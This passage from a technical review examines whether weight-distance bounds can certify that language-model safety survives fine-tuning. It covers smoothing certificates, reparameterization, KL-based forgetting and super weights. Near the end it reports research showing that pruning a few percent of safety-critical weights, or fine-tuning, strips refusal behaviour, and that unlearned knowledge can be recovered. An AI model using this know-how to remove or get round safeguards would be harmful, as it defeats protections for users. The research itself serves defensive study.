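The radius grows in proportion to σ, but at p = 0.9, covering those ten steps requires σ = 0.055, nearly three times the size of a typical weight. Noise of 0.006 already reduced Qwen's coding score to zero. One appendix in the paper gives σ as 0.03 instead of 0.003. If 0.03 is correct, the radius is 0.038, still about half the length of the shortest run.

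If the ten harmful steps destroy the ordinary model's safety behaviour within their length of 0.071, no other method can soundly guarantee that behaviour in all directions out to that distance. Tightening the proof would therefore solve only part of the problem, because length alone does not separate harmful updates from harmless ones.

### Sparse and dense updates

An update that changes k weights by an amount a has length a√k. A radius of 0.0038 therefore allows any of the following:

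- a change of 0.0038 to one weight
- a change of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, one bfloat16 step near 0.02, to about 1,000 weights
- a change of 4 × 10⁻⁸ to all 7.6 billion

A small, targeted edit can thus fit inside the radius, but ordinary post-training is unlikely to. Wang found that post-training left only 2 of the 339 weight arrays in Qwen2.5-7B unchanged, both small bias vectors, and none of the 291 in Llama-3.1-8B. An array counts as changed if even one entry differs, so these counts alone do not show that every weight moved.

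Freezing most of the network may also help, because noise then has to be added only to the weights that an update can change. The formulas stay the same, but for a given σ the noise vector is much shorter, so the model may tolerate a larger σ and have a larger radius. This gain would have to be measured for each choice of trainable weights.

### The guarantee covers only the noisy copies

Both formulas apply to the average over noisy copies of the updated model. They give no guarantee for the updated model without noise, which is the version people normally deploy.

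The noise has so many dimensions that its length is almost constant, at about 260 with a standard deviation of about 0.002. The noisy copies therefore lie in a thin shell around the updated weights. Every model within a distance of 250 of those weights could be unsafe without noticeably lowering the average, because the noisy copies would practically never include one of them.

Bansal and colleagues saw such a difference in practice. They trained image classifiers to carry a watermark, which is a set of marked images that the model labels in a way its owner has chosen. If someone else's model gives the same odd labels, it was probably copied. They tried to remove the watermark from a classifier trained on small photographs (the CIFAR-10 data set) with 50 passes of fine-tuning. Afterwards, the noisy copies still gave the chosen labels for 100% of the marked images (the median over copies),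 while the model without noise did so for only 9.4%. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the fine-tuning went beyond the certified radius, but it shows that the noisy copies can be a poor guide to how the model at their centre behaves.

An operator has to run the noisy model to benefit from the guarantee, and noise of 0.003 already makes Qwen2.5-7B worse at coding. Drawing new noise for every request would make the guarantee apply to the average reply. Chen and colleagues suggest that a single draw is enough in practice, and they cite an inequality that limits how far one draw can fall below the average. But that inequality requires the original score to have a finite Lipschitz constant, and the score on a pass-or-fail benchmark doesn't have one because it jumps whenever an answer changes.

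A weaker guarantee holds for a single draw. If the average score is at least 0.9, at most 20% of draws can score 0.5 or less, since a larger share would pull the average below 0.9. An operator could also test the chosen copy directly, but the result would cover only the prompts in the test.

### Training models to tolerate more noise

Training with noise can raise the σ that a model tolerates, and with it the radius. Bansal and colleagues trained the watermark while adding noise of up to σ = 1 to the weights of a ResNet-18 classifier. They certified the median accuracy on the marked images using 10,000 noisy copies. The result was 100% for changes up to 0.6, 93% at 0.8, 51% at 1 and 5% at 1.2. (Weights in different networks have different scales, so these distances are not comparable with Qwen's.)

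These radii are substantial compared with the worst case. When Bansal and colleagues searched for the most damaging weight changes, a distance of 1.8 was enough to cut ordinary accuracy to 8.4%, no better than guessing among ten classes. A certificate that extends to 1 therefore covers more than half that distance. Fine-tuning still left the certified region quickly, moving the weights by 2.85 in its first pass over the data at a low learning rate and by about 20 at a rate ten times higher.

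The added robustness reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89.3% to 86.0%. Raising σ to 1.2 increased the certified watermark accuracy at a distance of 1 from 51% to 98%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to 84.2%. Training failed when σ was 1.5 and the other settings were unchanged.

The small language models that Chen and colleagues trained with noise, described in the previous section, use the GPT-2 design and noise of 0.01. In a longer run of 300,000 steps, the noise-trained model's loss on the original kind of text was 2.97, compared with 2.94 for the ordinary model. Both models then learned from Alpaca's instructions at nearly the same rate, but the noise-trained one forgot less. Its loss on the original text rose to 3.37, while the ordinary model's rose to 3.49.

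In the shorter run, adding noise of 0.035 after training raised the noise-trained model's loss to 3.52. The ordinary model reached the same loss at about half that noise. Noise training therefore roughly doubled the tolerable σ, and would roughly double the radius. Even if a pass-or-fail score stayed at 0.9 with noise of 0.035, the radius would be only about 0.045. The shortest fine-tuning distance plotted for these models was 0.56, so noise training reduced forgetting in practice at distances that the theorem does not cover.

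Larger models have wider basins, which suggests they may tolerate more noise without special training. Chen and colleagues conjecture that, as models grow, the guaranteed region will expand and the distance needed to learn a task will shrink, until fine-tuning stays inside the region. Their argument relies partly on theory about infinitely wide networks, and they accept that current models have not reached this point. Going from 7 to 32 billion weights might roughly double the radius, but even that is small compared with the gaps in the table above.

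A wider radius also restricts learning, because the theorem applies to scores on new tasks too. An update of length r can raise the smoothed score on a new task from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). If an update is just long enough that a safety score of 0.9 could fall to 0.5, it can raise a new-task score of 0.1 to at most 0.5. Raising that score further requires a longer update, for which the guaranteed safety score is below 0.5.

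### Certifying that removed knowledge stays hard to recover

This upper limit is useful when the aim is to prevent learning. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studies photographs that their owners alter before publishing so that a classifier trained on them does badly on normal photographs. Small changes to the classifier's weights can undo this protection. Fine-tuning one such classifier on 5% to 10% of the normal training set raised its accuracy from about 10% to nearly 80%, even with a tight cap on how far the weights could move.

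They therefore derived an upper limit on the accuracy of noisy classifiers whose centre lies within a distance η of a reference model. The method measures the accuracy of many noisy copies of the reference model and takes a high percentile. For example, suppose η equals σ and 98.9% of the copies have an accuracy at or below some value. After any shift of length η, at least 90% of the noisy copies will still be at or below that value. A low limit means that high accuracy is hard to recover within a distance η of the reference model, at least for noisy models.

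Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, apply the same theorem to *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. They also tested whether the removed knowledge could be recovered. After removing one class of photographs from a classifier, they trained it on 10% of that class's normal images and capped the change in the weights at 0.4 or 0.8. Accuracy on the class returned almost to its earlier level for two unlearning methods, one that reverses the usual training steps and one that estimates each example's influence on the weights. When they had removed the class by fine-tuning on the remaining data, recovery was no easier than for a model retrained without the class.

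A second theorem extends the limit to other models produced by certified unlearning, whose weights are statistically hard to distinguish from those of a retrained model. Each model would then not need separate certification. As written, though, the theorem allows a model to lie η from the reference and then move by another η, but its limit holds only for a total shift of η. The proof covers only the first shift. Allowing both would require the weaker limit for 2η.

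The restriction to noisy copies is more serious for knowledge recovery than for safety. An operator who wants a safety guarantee can choose to run a noisy model, but someone trying to recover knowledge has no reason to add noise. They can search for the exact weights that work best, and the theorem does not limit their accuracy. It also does not cover weight changes larger than η.

The distance the weights must move to recover a removed ability also doesn't determine how quickly training recovers it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that replacing a network's weights with different ones that compute the same function can change how fast gradient descent relearns what was removed. They constructed a model that contains no information about the removed data by either of two standard measures,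 yet recovers the lost ability in a single gradient step. They conclude that a certificate of slow recovery must also constrain how the attacker's training proceeds.

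## Why weight distance depends on how a network is written

Networks with very different weights can compute the same function. For example, the network f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁x) has two weights. With (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), it outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. With (100, 0.01), it does the same, because the first weight multiplies the input by 100 and the second divides the result by 100. The Euclidean distance between these two settings is about 99.

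Lowering w₂ by 0.01 reduces the output of the balanced network, (1, 1), by 1%. In the lopsided network, (100, 0.01), the same update sets w₂ to zero, so the output becomes zero for every input.

### Valid bounds and fixed thresholds

A sensitivity bound stays valid when the weights are rescaled, because the Lipschitz constant changes with them. For x = 1, the Jacobian (w₂, w₁) has length 1.41 in the balanced network and 100 in the lopsided one. The bound for the lopsided network therefore correctly allows a much larger output change for the same update.

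But the bound can be extremely loose. Suppose we replace the balanced network with the lopsided one. The update has length 99, and the Jacobian's length reaches 100 along the way, so the bound allows the output to change by about 9,900, although the output doesn't change at all. Gonon and colleagues show that bounds based on ordinary distance can be arbitrarily loose in this way.

A fixed distance threshold can fail. Suppose tests on the balanced network show that updates of length 0.01 change its output by at most about 1.4%, and an engineer adopts 0.01 as a safe limit. The same limit permits an update that erases the lopsided network's output. The certified radii in the previous section avoid this problem because each radius depends on a score measured around the weights it covers.

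### Arbitrarily sharp copies

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the same rescaling in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to show that networks computing the same function can differ greatly in sharpness. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). But it divides the loss's second derivatives with respect to the earlier layer's weights by α² and multiplies those with respect to the later layer's weights by α². At any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, a suitable α can therefore make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

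For the two-weight network with loss ½(f(1) − 1)², the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2 at weights (1, 1) and 10,000 at (100, 0.01), even though both settings have zero loss and give identical outputs.

In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. If r eigenvalues are nonzero and the smallest layer has n weights, then for any chosen number, some rescaling raises at least r − n eigenvalues above it.

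Worst-case sharpness has the same weakness. If one layer is shrunk until its norm equals the search radius, and the next layer is enlarged to compensate, the search can set the shrunken layer to zero, which leaves a network that gives the same output for every input. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region makes every minimum count as equally flat instead, because the rescaled copies extend that region without limit and give it infinite volume. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for sharpness measured only within a random subspace.

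These results show that lopsided copies exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Two fine-tuning runs from the same starting weights begin with the same scales, so comparing how far their weights moved still makes some sense. Comparing distances across different models is riskier, and so is applying a distance threshold after someone has rescaled the weights.

### Rewriting a transformer

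Transformers allow many more weight changes that leave the function the same. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) traces several of these to attention alone.

The simplest way to change a network's weights without changing its output is to reorder its neurons. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum over its neurons, so their order does not matter as long as each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. The same applies to the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward blocks. If the neurons' weights are roughly unrelated, shuffling them moves a weight matrix by about 1.4 times its Frobenius norm. By comparison, turning the base version of Qwen2.5-7B into a chat model moved its matrices by only 1.5% of their norms.

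Multiplying a normalization layer's gains by any positive number and dividing the weights that follow by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In the earlier last-layer example, a limit of 0.01 on the change in each row kept every logit within 0.64 of its old value. If all the gains are first multiplied by 10 and all the rows divided by 10, the same limit allows a logit to move by 6.4. The largest possible change in a token's probability rises from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of about 360,000.

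In attention layers, a broader kind of weight change leaves the output the same. Attention scores are dot products of queries and keys, so an invertible matrix applied to the queries cancels if the keys receive the matching inverse. The same cancellation works between the matrices that produce and read the values. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work showing that these changes, together with reordering whole attention heads, are the only symmetries of a basic attention layer, apart from exceptional weight settings.

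Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which limits the changes to queries and keys that cancel. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. A change to the queries and keys then cancels only if applying it before the rotations gives the same result as applying it after. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves only rotating and scaling each pair separately. For a head with 128 entries, this reduces the number of adjustable values from 16,384 to 128. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the same condition and notes that more changes cancel if several pairs rotate at the same speed.

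Weight distance therefore still depends on how the network is written when it uses rotary encoding. Multiplying all the query weights by 100 and dividing all the key weights by 100 still leaves every attention score unchanged, and rotary encoding does not restrict how the value weights can be rewritten without changing the output.

Engineers already use such changes to prepare models for quantization. Rounding does more damage when a few entries are much larger than the rest, and rotating the vectors can spread them out. *ARO* (2026) describes a result from quantization research showing that RMSNorm gives the same answer whether a rotation comes before or after it, once neighbouring matrices have absorbed its gains. Engineers can therefore rotate the vectors that pass between layers and adjust every connected matrix to match. *GaugeQuant* (2026) learns rotations for the values in attention,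 but not for the queries and keys, because rotary encoding restricts their rotations too much to help.

A random rotation typically moves a large matrix by about 1.4 times its norm. The rotated model would exceed a distance limit even though, before rounding, it computes exactly the same function as the original.

### Measuring changes relative to the weights

One remedy is to measure each weight's change as a fraction of that weight. If each weight in the two-weight network changes by at most 1%, the output changes by at most 1.01² − 1 ≈ 2%, whether the weights are (1, 1) or (100, 0.01).

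Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and co-authors introduced in 2021 for the training method ASAM, limits each weight's change in proportion to the weight's size. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that multiplying a weight by some factor therefore multiplies its permitted changes by the same factor, so rescalings that preserve the network's function, such as those around normalization layers and between queries and keys, don't change the set of functions it can reach. Their version still depends on the scale of the logits unless each set of logits is first divided by its standard deviation.

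The method fails under rotations. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (1, 0), and a 45-degree rotation turns them into about (0.71, 0.71). If each weight can change by at most 1% of its own size, the original weight vector can change length but not direction, because the zero is fixed. The rotated vector can also change direction slightly, since one weight can rise while the other falls.

Dividing each layer's weight change by the norm of the whole layer handles rotations but not the scaling of single neurons. The perturbation lemma has this weakness even though it uses relative changes. If two layers each pass a pair of numbers through unchanged, the product of their spectral norms is 1. Multiplying one hidden neuron's incoming weight by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves the network's output the same but raises the product to 100.

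The table shows whether the measured size of an update stays the same if someone rewrites the old and new networks in the same way.

| Measure | Whole layers rescaled | Single neurons rescaled | Neurons reordered | Vectors rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change relative to each layer's norm | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change relative to each weight | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
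| KL divergence between outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If someone rewrites only the new network, all three weight measures can report a large update where the function has not changed. Gonon and colleagues avoid this for rescaling by comparing *paths*. A path runs from an input through one neuron per layer to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. Without biases, their bound is

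sum of absolute output changes ≤ largest absolute input (or 1, if greater) × sum of absolute changes in path values

The two-weight network has one path, with value w₁w₂. This value is 1 for both (1, 1) and (100, 0.01), so the bound on the output change between them is correctly zero. Lowering w₂ by 0.01 changes the path's value by 0.01 in the first network and by 1 in the second, which matches the true output changes for x = 1.

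The bound requires that no weight changes sign, because sign changes can alter the output while leaving path values the same. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same path value, but for x = 1 the first pair outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Pruning and ordinary rounding meet this requirement, but fine-tuning may not, since even a small step can change the sign of a weight near zero.

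A large network has too many paths to list, but if no weight grows in size, as in pruning, two forward passes through modified copies of the network give the exact sum of the absolute changes over all paths. For plain layered networks, Gonon and colleagues prove that their bound, which uses this sum, improves on an older one based on the largest weight change. However, paths whose effects cancel in the output still count in full, and the total can grow quickly with depth. The theorem also excludes attention, so it does not cover transformers.

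### Letting the ruler change with the weights

A more general approach measures length differently at different weight settings, as in Riemannian geometry. The squared length of an update δ is δᵀMδ, where the matrix M, called the metric, depends on the current weights.

Fisher SAM uses the Fisher information matrix as M, so it measures a small update by its effect on the output probabilities. The exact measure does not depend on how the network is written. However, *Monge SAM* (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025) reports that the practical version uses the diagonal shortcut described earlier and adds a constant to avoid dividing by zero. The constant does not rescale with the weights, so the practical version is not exactly invariant.

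Jacobsen and Arvanitidis instead measure distance along the surface formed by plotting the loss above the weights, so a step up a steep slope counts as longer. Their method divides SAM's uphill step by √(1 + g²), where g is the length of the loss gradient.

Suppose the two-weight network's target output for x = 1 is 2, so neither version fits it yet. With a radius of 0.05, the predicted rise in loss from SAM's uphill step, based on the gradient, is 0.07 in the balanced network and 5 in the lopsided one. Under Monge SAM, the predicted rises are 0.04 and 0.05. But at a minimum the gradient is zero, and Monge SAM becomes ordinary SAM, as Jacobsen and Arvanitidis note. If the target is 1, both versions are at a minimum, so the curvatures of 2 and 10,000 from the earlier example matter as much as before. They describe Monge SAM as invariant to reparameterization, but its steps near a minimum still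 depend on the scale of the weights.

Kristiadi and co-authors argued in 2023 that the apparent loss of invariance comes from transforming the weights without transforming the metric. Converting the balanced network into the lopsided one turns a step of 0.01 in w₂ into a step of 0.0001. If the new metric counts changes in w₂ 100 times as heavily and changes in w₁ a hundredth as heavily, the step again has length 0.01. Under this metric, the lopsided network's largest curvature is 2 instead of 10,000.

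The argument is correct, but it requires a record of the conversion. Someone who receives only the weights (100, 0.01) cannot tell whether to use the ordinary metric or the converted one. The argument also gives no reason to prefer the metric the balanced network started with. A metric used for a safety threshold has to reflect changes in behaviour, so choosing one requires looking at the outputs.

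*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) takes a related approach by defining flatness only after removing the directions in weight space along which the function stays the same. Writing the same function with different weights then does not count as movement. Two updates of the same length that do change the function can still have very different effects on it.

### Comparing outputs instead

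If two models compute the same function, the KL divergence between their outputs is zero on every input, however far apart their weights are. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this divergence predicts *forgetting*, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task.

They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They also tested a robot-control model. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting.

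To look for the cause, they took a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different output distributions solved the task. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting (R²) is explained by a quadratic fit to each measure of change.

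| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from old to new outputs, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the reverse direction | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations (Euclidean length) | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Some fine-tuning runs caused little forgetting even though they moved the weights far, and others caused a lot after a small move. Rescaling probably does not explain this, since fine-tuning began from an already trained network. A more likely reason is that the direction of an update matters more than its length, as it did in the maps of behaviour around language models.

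In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found more direct evidence for the role of KL divergence in forgetting. They calculated which correct labels would require the smallest KL divergence from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

They also found that counting changed weights can be misleading. Reinforcement learning seemed to alter only a few weights because the bfloat16 format rounded away the smallest updates. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

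KL divergence had an R² of 0.71 in the language-model experiments. The comparison with weight measures comes from the small network, so it does not show how large KL's advantage is in language models.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. They averaged forgetting over several tests, including two of safety. Removing the usual KL divergence penalty made little difference in most cases. They attribute the benefit to training on answers that the model currently produces, and found that regenerating those answers once per pass over the data was often enough.

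### A follow-up with mixed results

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, checked the link in a different setting, where models learn new facts from documents. One collection contained 5,000 invented news passages that contradicted the models' prior knowledge, and the other contained biomedical texts. The table gives the correlation between the KL divergence per token on the training text and forgetting on two tests. A positive correlation means that larger divergence went with more forgetting.

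| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that these results challenge KL divergence as a strong predictor of forgetting, but acknowledge that each correlation rests on only six data points. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. The biomedical texts also generally caused less forgetting, which left less to predict. The results therefore give no reason to rely on the earlier finding for this kind of training, though they don't refute it.

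The results of their attempt to limit KL divergence during training are more worrying. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news passages cut Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score from 80.7 to 65.8 and its mathematics score from 49.9 to 24.5. With a relatively strong penalty on KL divergence, the scores still fell to 69.8 and 27.6.

### Which inputs the comparison covers

A KL divergence measured on news passages shows how much the model's predictions on those passages have changed. Any link to the model's behaviour on other inputs is an empirical pattern, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain the mechanism behind it.

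A proof that behaviour stays the same on certain inputs needs the KL divergence measured on those inputs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence limits forgetting on an old task when averaged over that task's prompts and the old model's own partial replies. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning uses prompts from the new task, so it can guarantee little about the old one unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

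Pinsker's inequality gives a simple bound for safety. When a model's weights change, the probability of any event in its output changes by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the output distributions before and after the change. Suppose a model's replies to harmful requests are 100 tokens long, and the KL divergence averages 0.0001 per token, or 0.01 per reply. The refusal rate on those requests can then fall by at most √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. Keeping the fall below one point requires an average of less than 0.000002 per token. This bound holds for any architecture and any size of weight change, and it doesn't require knowing how the weights are scaled.

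A weight bound can cover prompts that nobody has run, if it is tight enough to be useful. An output comparison covers only the prompts in the test and, statistically, others from the same source. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from that source all keep their answers, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of prompts from the source have changed answers. As with the certified boxes, this figure does not apply to prompts written by an attacker.

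## Outlier weights and uneven sensitivity in language models

A single limit on how far the weights can move treats a change of 0.1 the same in every weight, although the effects can differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.2 and 1 and receives the inputs 50 and 1, so its weighted sum is 0.2·50 + 1·1 = 11. Raising the first weight by 0.1 adds 5 to the sum, which is 50 times the effect of raising the second weight by the same amount.

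A weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, because its effect also depends on the input it multiplies. If a large weight with a small input adds 1 to a total and a smaller weight with a large input adds 10, setting the smaller weight to zero changes the total more. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore score each weight by its size times the norm of the inputs it multiplies. Removing the half of LLaMA-7B's weights with the lowest scores cut its average accuracy from 60.0% to 54.2%, while removing the smallest half cut it to 46.9%.

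### Super weights

In some language models, a single weight is indispensable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, call such weights *super weights*. They are in the down projection, the last matrix of a feed-forward block, usually in an early layer. Most of the models examined have no more than three, but Phi-3-mini has six.

One forward pass on one prompt is enough to find a candidate outlier weight. Each output of the down projection is a sum of inputs times weights. If one input and one output are both far larger than the rest, the weight connecting them probably accounts for most of that output. In layer 2 of Llama-7B, these spikes are at input 7,003 and output 3,968, which are the weight's column and row. Yu and colleagues then remove that weight and repeat the search until the largest spikes are mostly gone.

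The table shows how setting weights to zero affected Llama-7B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Change | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, output spike restored | 50.1% | 721 |

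Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so removing them was a larger update, but it did far less harm. Restoring the output spike recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight also acts in other ways. Removing it makes common words more likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%.

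Removing a weight is a large change to it, however, and smaller changes can be harmless. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3 and found that modest increases slightly improved accuracy.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already described the spikes that super weights produce. Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation *massive* if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the 40,000 or so activations between two layers qualify. The largest is about 2,600, and the median is 0.2. The massive activations always appear in the same two features, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. One of those features, number 2,533, is also the output row of the super weight that Yu and colleagues found in this model.

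Setting these activations to zero cut LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy from 69.0% to 36.8%. Setting them to their average values over other texts had almost no effect, so they act as constants that the model needs. After updating such a model, one can therefore run a few prompts to check whether the constants are still present.

Not every model depends on massive activations. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found that zeroing them raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 7.3 to about 18,000, but that of Phi-4 only from 6.1 to 6.2. They found no clear way to tell in advance which models would be badly affected. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* links the sudden growth of the vectors for tokens with these activations to the direction that a layer stretches most. The alignment that spectral-norm bounds assume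 does seem to occur here.

### Testing the published list

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed super weights from five models, using published coordinates to locate them. They measured accuracy on a set of school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
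| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Removing two weights from OLMo-1B was enough to destroy the model. Its largest weights have a magnitude of about 0.83, so the removal moved the weight vector by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.2.

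In five other models, they removed the two largest down-projection weights instead, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights. Two of them, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed their massive activations, so choosing weights by size probably missed the ones that matter.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialized subnetworks, may be less fragile. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, set the candidate weights to zero in four of these models, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text. Some candidates found with a single prompt disappeared when Wesel averaged over 100 varied prompts, so a spike alone does not prove that a weight is critical. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a few entire subnetworks are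 similarly critical.

The results also depend on the test. Qwen3-MoE still scored above chance on multiple-choice questions while writing gibberish, and OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy despite its enormous perplexity.

Critical weights also make hardware faults more dangerous, because one flipped bit in memory can change a stored weight drastically.

### Training only the critical weights

Subramanian and colleagues tried to adapt models efficiently by training only the few weights that matter most. With sets of 100 to 8,192 weights, accuracy on the science questions fell to about 25% in both OLMo models. Also training each weight's immediate neighbours in the matrix did not help. The table shows results for OLMo-1B, which scored 60.65% before training.

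| Weights trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 selected as critical | 25.3% |
| 4,096 selected as critical | 26.3% |
| 4,096 chosen at random in the same layers | 64.2% |
| Low-rank adapters on the down projections | 68.8% |
| Low-rank adapters on attention | 66.9% |

The second and third rows compare updates under the same rough limit on distance. Training took about 420 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, and the optimizer moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Each weight could therefore move by about 0.04, and a set of 4,096 weights could move a Euclidean distance of about 2.7. Within that distance, training one set cost the model nearly all of its performance, while training the other improved it. The 100 weights in the first row could move only about 0.4 in total. The result for the random set comes from a single run, so the comparison needs repeating.

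It is also unclear how many of the selected weights were critical. According to the paper's methods section, they were the largest weights, but according to its limitations section, they came from the activation-spike method. Since Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, even the set of 100 must consist mostly of other weights.

Freezing a model's known super weights is a sensible precaution that probably limits fine-tuning very little, because adapters on attention improved the model without changing any down projection. Super weights have to be identified through activations and removal tests, not by their size. Freezing a super weight doesn't keep the activation spike constant, because the spike is the product of that weight and a large input, and an update can still change the earlier weights that produce the input.

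### Outlier-aware quantization

Quantization already treats some weights differently. Four-bit rounding to evenly spaced values allows 16 levels. If all the weights in a group lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the levels are about 0.013 apart. Adding one weight of 1.4 to the group widens the spacing to 0.1, and every ordinary weight then becomes −0.1, 0 or 0.1. Limiting the outlier to 0.1 would keep the fine spacing but might destroy the model if the outlier is a super weight.

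Yu and colleagues avoided both problems by clipping the outliers, rounding all the weights, and then restoring the super weight to its original 16-bit value. This made rounding in large groups less harmful. They also rounded activations to eight bits while preserving the largest spike. In three Llama models, this gave 71% to 83% of the improvement from SmoothQuant, a method that rescales every activation channel.

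Two earlier methods protected super weights without identifying them explicitly. AWQ, which scales up important channels before rounding, enlarged Llama-7B's super weight by a factor of 12. SqueezeLLM keeps 0.05% of the weights at 16 bits, and these always included the super weights. All three methods reduce the typical damage from rounding, but none comes with a proven limit on it.

### Safety-critical weights

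Safety behaviour may also depend on a small share of the weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for other tasks. They scored each weight in Llama-2 chat models by

|weight × derivative of the loss with respect to that weight|

Each weight's score is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. The study averaged the scores over harmful requests paired with refusals to get a safety score for each weight, and separately over ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. It then selected the weights with the highest safety scores, excluding those that also ranked high for ordinary instructions.

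Removing less than 3% of the weights in this way raised the success rate of attacks on the 7-billion-weight model from zero to more than 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Removing the top safety weights without excluding the generally useful ones also destroyed safety, but accuracy fell to about 35%. When an attacker also manipulated the prompt or the way the model chose its tokens, removing less than 1% was enough.

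However, freezing the weights with the highest safety scores gave little protection. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca instructions.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. Freezing weights that are necessary for safe behaviour can also fail because training can damage that behaviour through other weights that already affect it. Suppose a refusal score has a derivative of 10 with respect to one weight and 0.5 with respect to each of 1,000 others. The gradient has length √(100 + 250) ≈ 18.7. Freezing the first weight only shortens it to √250 ≈ 15.8, so the worst update of a given small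 size still does about 85% as much harm.

### Disagreement over where safety sits

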